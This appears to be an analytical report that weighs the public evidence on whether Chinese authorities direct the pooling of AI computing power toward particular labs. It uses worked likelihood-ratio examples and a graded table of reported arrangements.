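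A price war can resemble state-provided capacity, because both make computing power cheap. From May 2026, DeepSeek and Tencent's cloud business cut their prices, and the three state telecom operators began selling packages of AI use, according to Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026). Low prices don't necessarily mean a subsidy. Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months, according to a leaked transcript of his meeting with investors. The transcript is on the Chinese financial site Gelonghui, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. A discount that only one lab can get would be better evidence of state support, although large customers often negotiate private discounts.

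A merger could put two research teams and their clusters under one management, as a single national project would. But the buyer would normally pay the other company's shareholders, and a listed company such as Zhipu would have to announce the deal. An announcement would weaken the case for state direction but not rule it out, because officials might still have arranged the merger.

Changes in chip purchases are harder to interpret. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their planned 2027 spending away from Nvidia chips and computing services. The American rule on remote access is an obvious reason, but the shift began earlier. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in June, Chinese technology executives already expected to raise the domestic share of their AI chip budgets from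 30 to 46 percent within a year. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026), which reports the survey, attributes the growing orders for domestic chips to a government instruction to find alternatives to Nvidia. This is some evidence that the state steers chip supply, but hardly any that it directs companies to share computing power, because each company would keep the chips it bought.

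### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An observer starts with a 5 percent probability that directed sharing has begun, or odds of 1 to 19. The observer then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent observation.

A newspaper reports that officials asked Alibaba to free servers for DeepSeek, and the observer gives the report a ratio of 3. Another newspaper describes the same request in more detail, and the observer gives that report a ratio of 4. DeepSeek then releases a model that seems to need more chips than it is known to have. DeepSeek could have rented the extra chips, so the observer gives the release a ratio of only 1.5.

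| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One newspaper report | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Both newspaper reports | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| Both reports and the large model | 18 to 19 | 49% |

This multiplication works only if the observations are independent, meaning that once it is known whether the claim is true, one observation does not make another more likely. If both newspapers relied on the same anonymous person, the observer should count only the more detailed report. The odds are then 6 to 19 (4 × 1.5 = 6), a probability of about 24 percent, which is half the figure reached by counting that person twice.

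The starting probability matters just as much. An analyst who treats all three observations as independent would move from 1 percent to 15 percent, or from 10 percent to 67 percent. Two analysts can therefore agree on every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether directed sharing is likely. It helps if they state their starting probabilities separately from their likelihood ratios.

### How one source becomes several

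Repetition of this kind is common in news about Chinese chips. In July, The Information reported that Beijing would allow some H200 purchases, citing two unidentified people. Bloomberg relayed the report, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's article, so all three versions rest on the same two people. In August, the Financial Times reported the first deliveries, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) repeated its account.

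Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes minutes of an investor meeting, probably the same meeting as in the leaked DeepSeek transcript. The minutes make it more likely that the transcript is genuine. But Liang is the source of the claims in both, so they don't independently confirm that DeepSeek is short of chips.

He was also speaking to investors during a funding round, so he had a reason to explain why DeepSeek needed money for chips. Similarly, when leaders of other Chinese AI companies complained about the shortage in January 2026, an analyst suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to allow H200 purchases, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). An executive might make such a complaint whether or not the state was helping the company, so it has a ratio close to 1. An exact number of chips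 is more useful because someone else may be able to check it.

### Reading plans as accomplished facts

The $295 billion data-centre plan shows how a proposal can be mistaken for a settled decision. In June 2026, Bloomberg described early discussions whose details could change. Two months later, The Business Times wrote that the project "will rely on" domestic suppliers for at least 80 percent of its technology. Officials had by then published a forecast of spending on the computing network, but not the 80 percent requirement. After the June report, shares in the data-centre company VNET rose 17 percent before the American market opened. That was evidence of what investors expected Beijing to do, but the plan itself had not advanced.

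Readers can also mistake "pooling" computing power for giving it to one lab. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bloomberg that a unified network would "pool fragmented regional resources" and give businesses broader access to computing power, which would spread the capacity among more users. RAND uses "pool" for the national network too, again without meaning that one lab would get the capacity.

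A plan usually has to become an adopted policy, a budget, a contract and then a working cluster before it provides any computing power. It is safest to claim only the latest stage the evidence supports. DeepSeek's proposed site in Ulanqab is a current example. Eastmoney reports that DeepSeek has reserved 160,000 Huawei chips, but a reservation for future products adds nothing to the computing power the company has today.

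### Reading silence as absence

The lack of a published order also doesn't prove that nothing has happened, because officials may have given guidance by telephone instead. The more likely real sharing would be to leak, the more a lack of reports counts as evidence against it.

Suppose state-directed pooling had a 30 percent chance of reaching the press within a year, and there were no false reports. A year without a report would then be 0.7 times as likely if pooling were happening as if it weren't, which would lower a 5 percent probability of pooling to 3.6 percent. If the chance of a leak were 80 percent, a year without a report would lower the probability to 1 percent.

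Private talks between officials and AI companies do leak. In July 2026, *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* (Huang and Li) described discussions about delaying model releases and restricting foreign users that were still at an early stage. The guidance on H200s also leaked. But leaks can't show how many instructions stayed secret. Some government work on chips is also deliberately secret. *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* (Buckley and Barnes) reports that China's main spy agency this year made overcoming Western technology barriers one of its goals.

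Whether outsiders would notice depends more on the amount of compute than on the level of secrecy. If officials took half of the mainland's chips from their current users, thousands of customers would notice, so several months without complaints would be strong evidence that this had not happened. Alibaba could probably lend a few thousand chips to another lab without any customer noticing.

The absence of many other traces should hardly change the estimate, because an observer would expect it whether or not sharing was happening. Sharing could happen without a published order, a speech naming the lab, a visible change at the data centre or credit in a technical paper. A transfer of 50,000 H100e could also go unnoticed in Alibaba's accounts.

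A continuing chip shortage at the supposed leading lab would be evidence against pooling. Eastmoney reports that DeepSeek limited free users to about 40,000 characters per input from 16 November and had at least eight service interruptions after the start of October. These problems would be less likely if DeepSeek were receiving a large pool of chips, though it might have used all the extra chips for training. In the transcript on Gelonghui, Liang says that large internet companies might be getting well over 100,000 chips from Huawei, compared with DeepSeek's 16,000. A government that had chosen DeepSeek as its leading lab would probably have arranged a larger share for it. This evidence does not rule out pooling for another recipient, such as Zhipu or a military laboratory.

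If a lab suspected of receiving a large amount of extra compute had not produced a larger or better model after more than a year, that would also count against pooling. Three months would be too soon to draw that conclusion.

### The search for a real case

English-language web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no case of state-directed sharing of computing power since 2025, but they would have missed any case reported only in Chinese. The closest reports describe voluntary cooperation or other kinds of state involvement.

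The Wall Street Journal's report that officials gave Huawei priority at SMIC describes the case closest to pooling. If the report is right, other chip designers may have lost supply to a rival, but no AI company had to give up compute it was already using. The Financial Times reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips, but this concerned DeepSeek's choice of hardware, and no other company had to provide that hardware.

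The talks that Huang and Li describe were about protecting Chinese technology from foreign adversaries. Buckley and Barnes' article is about getting chips past American controls, and a published summary of it mentions a state security team that helps companies get chips. Such a team could favour one company over another, but there is no public evidence that it moves chips between companies.

Liang also says in the leaked transcript that DeepSeek is willing to help competitors, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, run its models. He presents the help as part of DeepSeek's commitment to publishing its models, and it involves technical knowledge, not computing capacity. But an outsider who saw engineers from these companies working together might suspect a national project.

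### Grading the public record

An arrangement is documented if official texts, company filings or named participants show that it exists. It is reported if the evidence comes mainly from journalists' unnamed sources, and inferred if it only follows plausibly from other facts. It is unsupported if there are only scenarios and general arguments.

| Arrangement | Grade | Main basis | Important gap |
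|---|---|---|---|
| Steered chip supply | Reported | Unnamed sources describe approvals for each company; Nvidia confirms that China limits imports | Whether officials also divide Chinese-made chips among developers, which is at most inferred |
| Spare-capacity trading | Documented | Ministries and state media describe working platforms | How much private capacity is on them |
| State-provided capacity | Documented on a small scale | City vouchers; Baidu's work on a state laboratory's chips | A large cluster for a leading lab, which is unsupported |
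| Directed sharing | Unsupported | Scenarios and arguments from state power | Any confirmed request or transfer |
| Single national project | Unsupported | AI 2027 and similar scenarios | Any sign of joint management |

These grades describe the public evidence, so an unsupported arrangement could still exist in secret. A documented arrangement might not help a leading lab. For example, Xinhua reported that the industry ministry issued a notice in 2026 on lowering the cost of compute for small and medium-sized companies. The notice is clear evidence of government involvement, but it would spread computing power more widely.

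### When to say that directed sharing has begun

Raising a 5 percent probability to 90 percent requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171. A single anonymous report is very unlikely to be that strong, and a satellite image can't be, because it doesn't show who uses the chips.

A convincing case would need at least two independent accounts of an official request and one separate piece of evidence that computing capacity was transferred. The accounts could come from a manager at the company that gave up the capacity and an engineer at the lab that received it. Both would need direct knowledge of the request, and they would have to agree on roughly which servers it covered. The separate evidence could be that customers lost access to those servers, or technical records of the lab's jobs running on them.

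If each account had a likelihood ratio of 10 and the transfer a ratio of 3, the probability would rise from 5 to 94 percent. The two accounts alone would raise it to 84 percent, but they might describe a request that the company never carried out. An authentic written order could replace both accounts, but there would still have to be evidence that the chips moved, because the company might not have obeyed the order.

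A verified contract could be enough to withdraw the finding if it showed that the lab had rented the same servers, for the same period and at the usual price, before officials made their request, since the lab would then have had the compute anyway. A contract signed after the request would be much weaker evidence, because a company under pressure might sign one to make the transfer look like an ordinary rental. A ministry's denial would not be enough, since officials would probably deny a secret arrangement whether or not it existed.
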